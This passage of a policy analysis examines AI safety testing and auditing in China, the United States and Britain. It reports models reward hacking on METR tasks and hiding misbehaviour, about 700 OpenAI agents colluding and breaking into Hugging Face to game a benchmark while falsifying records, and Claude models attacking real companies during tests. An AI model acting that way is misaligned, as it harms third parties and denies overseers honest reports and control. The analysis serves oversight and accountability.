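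The state limits what Chinese universities and public laboratories can publish. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* (2026), notes that official rules dictate how Chinese researchers and companies disclose network vulnerabilities. Zhipu built a public ledger of software flaws found by its model GLM-5.3, and claimed to list only flaws that were already public. The ledger later disappeared from the company's website, and Zhipu now says it will publish future findings through state databases. It is unclear whether the rules would cover a phrase that traps a chatbot in a loop, but they would be much more likely to apply if a university found that an agent could break into a hospital's server.

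### Work for the state, and Tsinghua's companies

Academics also work directly with state testers. For example, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Nanjing University helped CAICT disclose and patch a flaw in the agent OpenClaw. Such work can help academics more quickly reach the people who can fix a problem. But they may not want to offend their partner, and any contract may let the client decide what they publish.

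Like the testing company RealAI, a leading developer grew at least in part out of Tsinghua University. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI wrote with Zhipu, describe the developer as "derived from technology transfer of Tsinghua University". (Zhipu calls itself Z.AI in English.)

That description does not establish that Tsinghua owns shares in Zhipu today or controls it. Even if it has neither shares nor control, researchers at a Tsinghua laboratory might have former colleagues at Zhipu, or students who hope to work there, and a harsh report from their laboratory on DeepSeek would help Zhipu. A Tsinghua report on any large model should therefore disclose any shares in Zhipu, research money from it and recent jobs there, and a laboratory at another university should repeat the important tests. Repeating them is easy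 when the weights are public and the method is published, so the conflict of interest does less damage than it would in a confidential audit.

A professor who designs a benchmark and owns part of a testing company has a dual role, like the firms that helped draft the filing standard. There is no evidence that RealAI's founders have done this. The university can reduce the risk by keeping the people who write its public benchmarks out of the company's sales work.

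### Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for many of the frontier risks that the filing test leaves out. It uses a framework that it wrote with Concordia AI. The framework sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings. Testers judge where a model falls relative to these lines by considering what it can do, who might misuse it and where it is deployed. For example, a model that can correct a failed pathogen experiment is more worrying if anyone can use it anonymously than if only a hospital's staff can.

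Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) presented the first results. They covered seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed even the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models reached the yellow zone for deception or self-replication.

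The absence of red results is reassuring only to the extent that the red lines are strict. The laboratory helped set those lines and graded models against criteria it wrote itself. It published both the criteria and the grades, so outsiders who think a line is too lenient can argue for a stricter one.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the evaluation in February. It lists 13 models available by the end of January, eight Chinese and five American. Seven have public weights, including Zhipu's GLM-4.7 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, and six are proprietary, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper shows at least one sign of haste, since the text introducing the models says that they include Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral, none of which is on the list.

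To test cyber offence, the team gave models hacking puzzles in a sealed computer environment and 32 simulated networks to attack. The models quickly solved puzzles of low and medium difficulty but consistently failed those that required long planning, and they seldom recovered from a first mistake. Newer models may well do better.

The findings on deception are probably more durable. Liu and colleagues report that contaminating 1% to 5% of a model's training examples was enough to make it dishonest on unrelated subjects. If a pharmacy chain fine-tuned Tansy on 10,000 old customer conversations, 100 to 500 bad ones might be enough to make it dishonest, even if the original model had passed its tests.

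The team also tested remedies. In its best case, one reduced by 62% the shift in opinion that a persuasive model could cause. Safety reminders gave only superficial protection to agents that learned bad habits from their own memories and tools.

The update includes no new tests of biological risks, chemical risks or collusion. Readers who want the laboratory's view on whether the January 2026 models help with pathogens have to rely on its tests of older models.

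The laboratory names the models it tests, but it also has ties to industry. According to Concordia AI, it published a paper with ByteDance and others in March 2026 on how safely models handle scientific subjects. Its list of models under test in February had included two from ByteDance. Its director, Zhou Bowen, co-wrote the February update and chairs the standards group WG9. The laboratory also makes AgentDoG, a safety product that monitors agents. Its creators argue that it is better than GPT-5.2 at diagnosing why an agent went wrong. They released AgentDoG openly, along with a test of 500 human-checked agent interactions, so others can verify the claim.

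### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, and repeats its tests as new models appear. The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. In the launch post, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* (2025), Concordia AI calls the platform the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

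The monitor relies largely on existing public benchmarks. Some measure ability, such as finding errors in a laboratory protocol, and others measure safety, such as refusing to help make a toxin. The monitor gives each model a Capability Score and a Safety Score. Separating the two is useful because a model with little skill in biology that refuses nothing may be less dangerous than an expert model that refuses most of the time.

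The headline finding in 2025 was that the highest Risk Index reached by any model so far had risen within a year by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. This record can't fall, even if every later model is safer, and it tends to rise as more models come out. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 100 and models were not getting riskier, the highest of ten scores would average about 91 and the highest of 30 about 97, a 6% rise due only to the larger number of models. Increases of 31% or 50% are hard to explain this way alone, but they apply to the riskiest model, not the typical one. The GPT and Claude families stayed at low risk throughout.

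Benchmarks sometimes give conflicting results. Concordia AI reported that 40% of models refused more than 80% of requests on one set of harmful biology prompts, but only 15% did on another. Publishing both results is useful because a developer could truthfully advertise either one.

Some of the benchmarks are also becoming too easy. The top score on a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities rose from 55.4 to 91.7 in one year. If the maximum is 100, the test will soon be unable to distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one.

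In a report released on 29 May 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform in Shanghai on 19 July. On 12 August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. These results may not be comparable with the 2025 figures, which looked far better, because the new version may have changed the scale as well as the models measured on it.

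Concordia AI describes itself as an independent social enterprise. Social enterprises can be funded by grants, consulting fees or both, so the label does not show who pays for the monitor or whether any funders develop models. Its other work creates clearer conflicts of interest. It wrote one risk framework with Shanghai AI Lab and another with Zhipu, and it has joined WG9, so it may rate a developer that it also advises or works alongside.

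In the 2025 tests against 31 methods of jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80. This offers some reassurance about the tester's independence, because a Chinese organisation that wanted to please Chinese developers or officials would be unlikely to publish such a result.

### What outsiders can learn from public access

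Outside tests matter more in China because developers publish so few of their own. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released since 2021 by nine leading Chinese companies. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one at or before launch. Nine companies can't have released 857 flagship models, so the count must include many small models and variants, which makes the 3.6% figure look worse. But SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. The companies may have run such tests privately.

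An outsider using the public version of a model can prove that a fault exists but not that it is absent. With a closed model, the outsider lacks the unfiltered test account that the CAC's examiners get, so it is hard to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. The developer can change either without notice.

Open weights remove many of these limits. Tse and colleagues point out that some research into what happens inside a model requires its weights, which an ordinary programming interface does not provide. Testers with the weights can also attack a model with the tools criminals would use, and retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. But most developers of open models do not release the training data or the training software, so even these testers can't repeat the whole training process or search the data for the cause of a fault.

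Neither kind of access shows what happens inside the company. Colville read the developers' technical papers and found accounts of agents that exploited network access their test environments already allowed, and of some that crashed internal systems, but none of an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment. Either this has not happened or nobody has published it. A university cannot tell which by testing a released model, because the answer is in the developer's incident records. The rules that took effect in 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

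### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit. Its representatives call it China's version of an AI safety institute, but it does not appear to test models. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition whose main job is to represent China in international discussions and advise the government.

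Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab, CAICT and CCID, the industry ministry institute whose testing centre also certifies products. Singer and colleagues were surprised to find CCID on the list because it has little connection to AI safety. They suggest it may be there to provide support services or to speak for industrial development. Tsinghua is at the centre of the association, whose listed address and telephone number are both at the university. The leading figures include Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

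The association's leaders say that the government supports it. Singer and colleagues find the claim credible, but they could not establish the exact relationship and think the ambiguity is deliberate. The association's Chinese name puts "development" before "safety" and calls the body a research network, while its English name reverses the order and calls it an association. Foreign governments may therefore think it is more like the British or American institutes than it is.

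Several members do test models, so a foreign institute that wants to compare results would do better to approach one of them directly, though Singer and colleagues warn that the quality of the members' evaluations is sometimes unclear. The association itself would be an awkward tester, because a failing grade for a Chinese model would embarrass the country it represents abroad. It would also have to explain how it could judge Zhipu fairly when so many of its experts are at Tsinghua.

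### Ethics reviews by outside centres

New rules also subject universities and laboratories to outside checks. On 2 April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued measures on AI ethics reviews. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees that review AI projects before work begins. A draft had required a committee only "where conditions permit", but Concordia AI reports that the final text dropped that exception.

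An institution can instead pay a third-party service centre to do its reviews. Certain high-risk projects also need a review by experts. A centre may do this too, but the same centre cannot do both reviews of one project. Suppose a university wants to train a model that designs proteins. If one centre approves the plan, another body has to do the expert review, so that no centre has to decide whether its own first judgement was wrong.

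The rule leaves other conflicts of interest in place. Two centres that often review each other's projects could become lenient with each other. And if the university both chooses and pays the centre, the centre has an incentive to keep the university happy.

Who is fit to run a centre, and what a good review looks like, will depend largely on standards that are still unfinished. CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute plan to develop these standards for centres, review procedures and reviewers' skills. CAICT has also signalled that it may set up its own centre. It would then be selling reviews under standards it had helped to write, in competition with any university or private company that entered the market. A body other than CAICT should check that centre, and the ministry that issued the measures is poorly placed to do so because CAICT belongs to it.

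## METR, Irregular and the outside testing of American frontier models

Anyone can test a released American model through its public interface. To test a model before release, or without its safeguards, an outsider needs the developer's help, and American developers mostly decide for themselves whether to give it. They have given it to METR, a non-profit that refuses money from AI companies, and to Irregular, a start-up that has AI companies as customers.

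### The developers' case for outside testing

The Frontier Model Forum sets out the developers' case in its 2025 report on third-party assessments. It argues that internal teams know their own systems best but that outsiders can complement them, particularly when a test involves classified material that a developer may not have.

The Forum's report covers three quite different kinds of work. One is confirmation, in which an assessor checks the developer's own tests. If Orrin reports that Tansy falls just short of a danger threshold, the assessor might rerun the tests nearest the threshold, or check whether they measure the right ability and whether the results justify Orrin's conclusion. Reruns can expose scoring errors or show that the result depends on the exact wording of a prompt.

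In what the Forum calls robustness work, the assessor tests the same safety claim with methods it chooses itself. A claim is more credible when several outsiders support it using different methods. The Forum's examples are METR's tests of whether models can do AI research by themselves and Apollo Research's tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer's wishes.

Supplementation means adding outside skill or labour to the developer's own testing, such as having a biosecurity specialist design a test for internal use. The Forum acknowledges that this is less about evaluating safety claims. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, it may not be third-party work, because the developer stays in control. A developer can still list it under "third-party assessments" alongside the other two.

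The Forum acknowledges that few organisations can do this work, that no technical standards exist for frontier capability tests, and that nobody has settled how to fund them. It is less demanding of its own members, who engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals" and give them only the minimum information necessary. Developers have good reasons to protect model weights and trade secrets, but these terms let them decide how much an assessor can find out.

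### METR's money and terms of access

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Most of its income comes from donations by foundations, individuals and the British government's AI Security Institute, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it now refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It was previously open to gifts from such employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding, as its founder, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*.

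METR does accept free use of models. Its *Featured Research* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided access and tokens. Barnes counts this among METR's conflicting incentives, since several developers provide free access for research even when METR isn't evaluating their models. In one six-day investigation in the summer of 2026, METR used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits. METR can't pay salaries with credits, so they are probably less corrupting than a fee, but a developer that disliked a report could stop giving them. METR has largely avoided being paid by the companies it evaluates, but it still depends on them for access.

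Apollo Research takes the opposite view on payment and generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price, because it believes evaluation should grow into an established industry. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as miscellaneous grants and investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also recuses staff with a financial interest in the company under test. These rules would exclude the refunds that Taobao filing agents offer, but they cannot remove an evaluator's hope of being hired again.

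METR also has to keep secrets, and its *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Developers are more likely to share a model on these terms, but the public may not learn that a test is under way.

Developers' control over a report before publication varies by project. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with several companies, METR sent participants a draft a week before the planned publication date to notify them, not to seek their approval. The companies could still have confidential material redacted. METR made a subjective judgement about which redactions were important enough to flag, and it did not flag the removal of some details that supported its main claims.

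Participants also had a "silent exit option", which presumably let a company withdraw without the public finding out. METR says it designed the pilot this way partly because its work relies on good relationships with companies. A reader of such a report can't tell whether a missing company never took part or withdrew because it didn't like what METR found.

### One model, three scores

METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June 2026, shows how much a developer may share with a tester and how much the tester's scoring rule matters. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided the final model and a "railfree" version, evidently one with fewer safeguards. It also gave METR the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), a guide for outside assessors on setting up the model, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire.

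METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a person. METR gave GPT-5.6 over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon therefore depended on how METR treated such attempts.

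| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The same attempts can give different time horizons depending on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves eight without cheating, cheats on six and fails six. Counting cheating as failure gives a 40% success rate and a horizon below 16 hours. Counting it as success gives a 70% success rate and a horizon above 16 hours. Excluding the six cheating attempts leaves eight successes out of 14, or 57%, and a horizon slightly above 16 hours.

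Each rule has a flaw. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for software work it didn't do. Discarding it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of that interval is equivalent to more than five years of full-time work. Because the longest tasks take people about a day, a horizon of 270 hours comes from extending a curve far beyond the data.

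METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art at software and research tasks, could not fully automate AI research, and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but part of the evidence came from the developer, and METR's independent measurement does little to support it.

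METR deserves credit for publishing all three numbers. A tester whose fee depended on the client's goodwill could have reported only the number that suited the client, and it would still have been arithmetically correct. METR's standard rule also predated the result, which makes it harder to choose a rule that produces a preferred verdict.

OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the report under a non-disclosure agreement. METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max disclosed the same requirement. METR says it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and that it did not change the report's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could still legally block any conclusion that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

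Testers rarely issue such a direct disclaimer, but METR has made the same point for years. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes an older statement in which METR described its early work with developers as informal pilots and said it did not yet have formal arrangements or guaranteed access.

METR also noticed that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour, but was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such incidents. METR might worry more if a later model seemed better behaved, because that model might only have learned to hide its faults from the monitoring system. METR says a conventional test before release can't settle whether this has happened, because an outsider would need deep access to the company's internal systems. Such access is hard to reconcile with the Forum's principle of giving assessors the minimum access.

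### Six days inside OpenAI

A month later METR obtained some of that access. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, when some broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, seemingly mainly to find out how the benchmark was scored so that they could cheat. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake.

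Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the investigation on OpenAI's premises. They agreed seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question.

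The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, how far the security breach extended, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. It also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, although the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after that.

The investigators had planned to spend two days on site. Their first draft relied on about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually shared about 1,300 transcripts. They substantially revised their report each time. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but could not search the company's systems themselves or run the unreleased model behind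 about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated that model.

To check whether they had the relevant transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the main message board. This is a sensible way to check evidence that someone else has selected, but it would miss any activity absent from both the transcripts and the message records, both of which OpenAI supplied. The investigators also say that agents communicated elsewhere.

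The three investigators had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. This was too much for them to read, so they used AI agents to do much of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR reports that the reviewing agents made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, and might have lied without the investigators noticing. At least 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the original agents had falsified, though the falsifications METR found were small and easy to spot.

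METR took no payment apart from the credits. OpenAI let it describe the broad scope and terms of the work, but could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. A statement at the top says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. This time METR did edit emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. It also admits that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its substantive conclusions.

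According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had earlier described a fuller inquiry that would trace the misbehaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. METR also saw a use for narrower investigations that establish basic facts quickly, and the one it carried out was narrow in this way.

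One comment on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates air crashes, and suggested a legal duty to grant it after serious incidents. The criticism of the terms seems right, but without OpenAI's voluntary invitation the public would have had only OpenAI's account and Hugging Face's. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not verify its claims.

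### What Irregular sells

Irregular is a commercial firm in the same market. CTech describes it as an Israeli AI security start-up founded in late 2023. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, previously worked at IBM, and its technology chief, Omer Nevo, at Google Research. Irregular provides environments in which other companies test their models' hacking abilities, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all used its services.

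In a typical exercise, the model has to attack a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The environment must be realistic, since the developer learns little from a model breaking into a toy network. It must also be sealed off from the internet, particularly because the developer often switches off the model's usual safeguards to see its full ability.

Anthropic describes such partners as providing independent, third-party assessments. But in the tests that went wrong in 2026, Anthropic supplied the model and the prompt, while Irregular supplied the environment. This arrangement looks closer to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation than to METR's work. With the work split this way, a flaw in the environment can go unnoticed because each company assumes the other has checked it.

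### Tests that reached real companies

On 30 July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records of 141,006 test runs and published the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. In six runs, all involving Irregular's environment, Claude models got into the real systems of outside organisations, three in total. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online.

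In the most serious case, a fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four, it eventually recognised that the system was real but continued. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. It had considered that the internet might be real, but convinced itself that it was not. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

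The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed until July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the time it published had not noticed any earlier. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, halted all its cyber tests the same day and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July.

Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. It listed precautions that either company could have taken, such as checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs during the tests and reading the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards. It also accepted that its own prompt had not limited where the model could look. Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible, which is not an admission of legal liability.

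Other developers disclosed similar incidents. The AI Incident Database records Meta's disclosure on 5 August that one of its models had exploited a weakness in a real service during a test with Irregular. OpenAI acknowledged that one of its models had compromised a website with the same name as a target in one of Irregular's exercises, and attributed this to a misconfiguration by Irregular. (In the separate Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents broke out of OpenAI's own test environment.) Google followed with a disclosure in September.

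Irregular said little at first about the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, a spokesperson called them "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and said there were no open issues, but would not say whether other clients had been affected. The spokesperson stressed that no model had escaped from a sealed environment or done anything sophisticated. Anthropic largely agrees that no model escaped and also describes the hacking methods as basic, but says Mythos 5 went to "extensive lengths" to publish its software.

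Irregular later published what it called key findings, which were poorly received. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that the post again gave no total number of incidents. Irregular argued that cases from a single test scenario were not materially separate, regardless of how many outsiders they affected. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, replied that a shared cause does not make several incidents one.

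Woodward also found three incompatible explanations of how a fictional company came to share a real one's name. Irregular cited human oversight, but also wrote that the real website was not widely known and that new websites can appear after someone has designed a test. The remedy depends on which is true. Rechecking old tests regularly, as Irregular proposed, would catch a website that appeared later, but it does not replace a proper search at the outset.

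Irregular made a fairer point about monitoring. Hacking tests constantly set off ordinary security software, and the logs are too long for people to read in full. But a sealed environment should send no traffic to the outside world, so an alert on outgoing connections would produce far fewer false alarms. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that Irregular should have solved its monitoring problem before offering testing services.

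Government testers can have similar problems. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had acted against real software developers in a test where the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. The institute named the models, said how many incidents there were and when it detected them, and committed to an independent review. It told The Record that it had found no harm and had notified the people affected. Irregular's post gave no comparable detail and did not say whether anyone had notified the outsiders affected by its tests.

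### Who is liable when a test causes harm

Suppose Orrin and a testing laboratory wrongly believe a test is sealed off, and Tansy, the model being tested, breaks into a dentist's booking system. The laboratory built the faulty environment. Orrin supplied Tansy, switched off its safeguards and wrote the prompt. Their contract may decide which of them bears the cost, but the dentist never signed it and could in principle bring a claim against either. In practice, the dentist would first have to learn of the break-in and then prove who had been careless, when Orrin and the laboratory hold the logs.

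Criminal law fits the Irregular cases poorly because computer misuse offences usually require a person who knows the access is unauthorised, and the staff thought the targets were fictional. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real, but a model can't be prosecuted. The Record could not establish whether police or regulators had opened investigations, and none of the four companies answered its questions about possible legal action.

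The absence of liability affects how carefully people test. At Anthropic's rate of one harmful run in 23,500, a laboratory that carries out 100,000 runs a year would expect about four. If each did $50,000 of damage to strangers, the yearly damage would be about $200,000. Monitoring that cost $100,000 and prevented nearly all of it would be well worth buying for a laboratory that had to compensate the victims. A laboratory that never pays would save money by doing without. (The costs here are invented, and Anthropic's rate mixes many kinds of test.)

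Making the testing laboratory pay for everything also has drawbacks. One bad run could bankrupt a small firm, so the firms most willing to accept the risk might be those with the least to lose. The developer, which chooses the model and the safeguards, would also have little reason to take care. Shared liability backed by compulsory insurance seems better, since an insurer would want to inspect the environment before writing the policy. For now, the main penalty for a careless tester is probably the loss of clients. The Forum describes accreditation for assessors as still in its early stages, so there is no established licence to withdraw.

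Anthropic plans more rigorous checks on its testing vendors. These checks are overdue as a security measure, but they also mean that the client will be inspecting the tester. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing an independent review of the incidents with METR, which would include access to all the transcripts and the ability to query the relevant models. As described, that is more access than OpenAI gave METR in the Hugging Face case, where the main model was unavailable.

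### The FrontierMath affair

A developer can also compromise an outside test by paying for it in secret. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. It measures ability, not safety, but people use scores on such benchmarks to judge how fast AI is advancing. OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch did not disclose the funding until December, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark for its model o3. In January 2025 it emerged that some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

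Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that Epoch had made a mistake. He said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder to be open with its contributors. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back some that OpenAI had not seen.

There is no good evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. The held-back set is still better protection than the agreement, because it doesn't require anyone to trust OpenAI. If a developer had trained on the problems it owned, its model would score much better on those than on the unseen ones, and Epoch could publish the gap. The Chinese filing test also needs a held-back set.

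Funding from a developer does not necessarily disqualify a benchmark, since somebody has to pay mathematicians to write hard problems. Keeping the funding secret did the damage, because contributors could not decide whether they wanted to help OpenAI and readers could not discount the score. Epoch AI's *Support us* now mentions the partnership with OpenAI and says that most of the organisation's money comes from grants and donations, with some from companies such as Google and from government agencies.

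### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to admitting embedded third-party evaluators, who work inside the developer instead of testing a finished model from a distance. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The pledges are voluntary, unlike the audits that some American states are beginning to require by law.

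Both companies had set small precedents. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. A test of the released model could not have found them, because the monitoring systems are not part of the model. The six days at OpenAI also showed the value of being able to go back and ask for missing data.

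A permanent presence at the developer would suit the problem METR raised in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators who see successive versions in training, and the incidents that monitoring catches, have a better chance of telling whether a model has become safer or has only learned to avoid detection. However, evaluators who share an office with the developers may come to see things as they do, and a developer can still confine them to a list of agreed questions. It would help if the evaluators' own employer chose them, if the developer could not end the arrangement quietly, and if someone other than the developer made the final decision on redactions.

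There is also a shortage of researchers to send. Barnes wrote that fundraising limits METR's recruitment to some degree, given what AI companies now pay. If a non-profit places its best researchers inside those companies for months at a time, some of them will probably receive job offers.

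## Governments that build a market for private auditors: California, Illinois and the United Kingdom

METR can test an unreleased model only when the developer gives it access. A government can reduce that dependence by ordering developers to hire an auditor, as Illinois did in July 2026. It can also regulate the auditors, as California decided to do two months later. Since 2025, the British government has aimed to help the auditing industry grow, and it hopes that customers will ask for audits. Under all three approaches, private bodies do the auditing, and the developer usually chooses and pays its auditor.

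### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has long argued, partly in joint work with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that governments should create what she calls regulatory markets. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents. It licenses private regulators, and every company in the industry has to buy the services of one. The private regulators write the detailed rules, inspect their clients and compete for business. The government checks whether each regulator's clients achieve the outcome, and withdraws that regulator's licence if they don't.

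Hadfield argues that ministries lack the expertise to write good technical rules for AI and take too long to revise them, whereas a private regulator could make money by finding a cheaper way to reach the same outcome. Companies might favor the most lenient regulator, but the government's check on outcomes is supposed to prevent this.

That check works badly when accidents are rare. Suppose each regulator has ten clients, and the chance that a client has a serious accident in any year is 1% under a good regulator and 3% under a lax one. After five years, the lax regulator has about a 22% chance of having had no serious accidents among its clients (0.97⁵⁰), and the good one has about a 39% chance of having had at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). For a catastrophe that might happen once in a century or never, the record would be useless, and the government would have to judge the regulators' methods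 instead, as California has chosen to do.

### California's register and its verifiers

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that, as CIO Dive reported, create a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI models. AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. SB 813 creates a higher status, the independent verification organization (IVO), for auditors with demonstrated expertise in AI risk.

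The final texts, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), both define a "covered AI audit" narrowly, as an examination of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI product needs to comply with state law. Checking whether Orrin has the incident-reporting procedure that a statute requires is a covered audit, but a laboratory's test of whether Tansy will give out poison recipes probably isn't, unless a statute makes that test part of Orrin's controls. The register and its independence rules may therefore not apply to most of the model testing that METR and Irregular do.

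| | Registered AI auditor (AB 1405) | IVO (SB 813) |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants the status | Government Operations Agency | Government Operations Agency |
| Timetable | Register open by 1 January 2029 | Criteria and procedures ready by 1 January 2028 |
| Compulsory? | Yes, for anyone who offers, sells or conducts covered audits | No |
| What the applicant hands over | Contact details, the California laws it audits under, any accreditations, its standard procedure and the basis for its claims of accuracy | Qualifications, evidence that it meets the agency's criteria, and its proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods |
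| Later reports | Updates within 90 days of a material change | A yearly report to the agency and the legislature |
| Grounds for losing the status | Any violation of the act | Misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity, failure to follow standards, or conduct that casts doubt on its integrity or competence |

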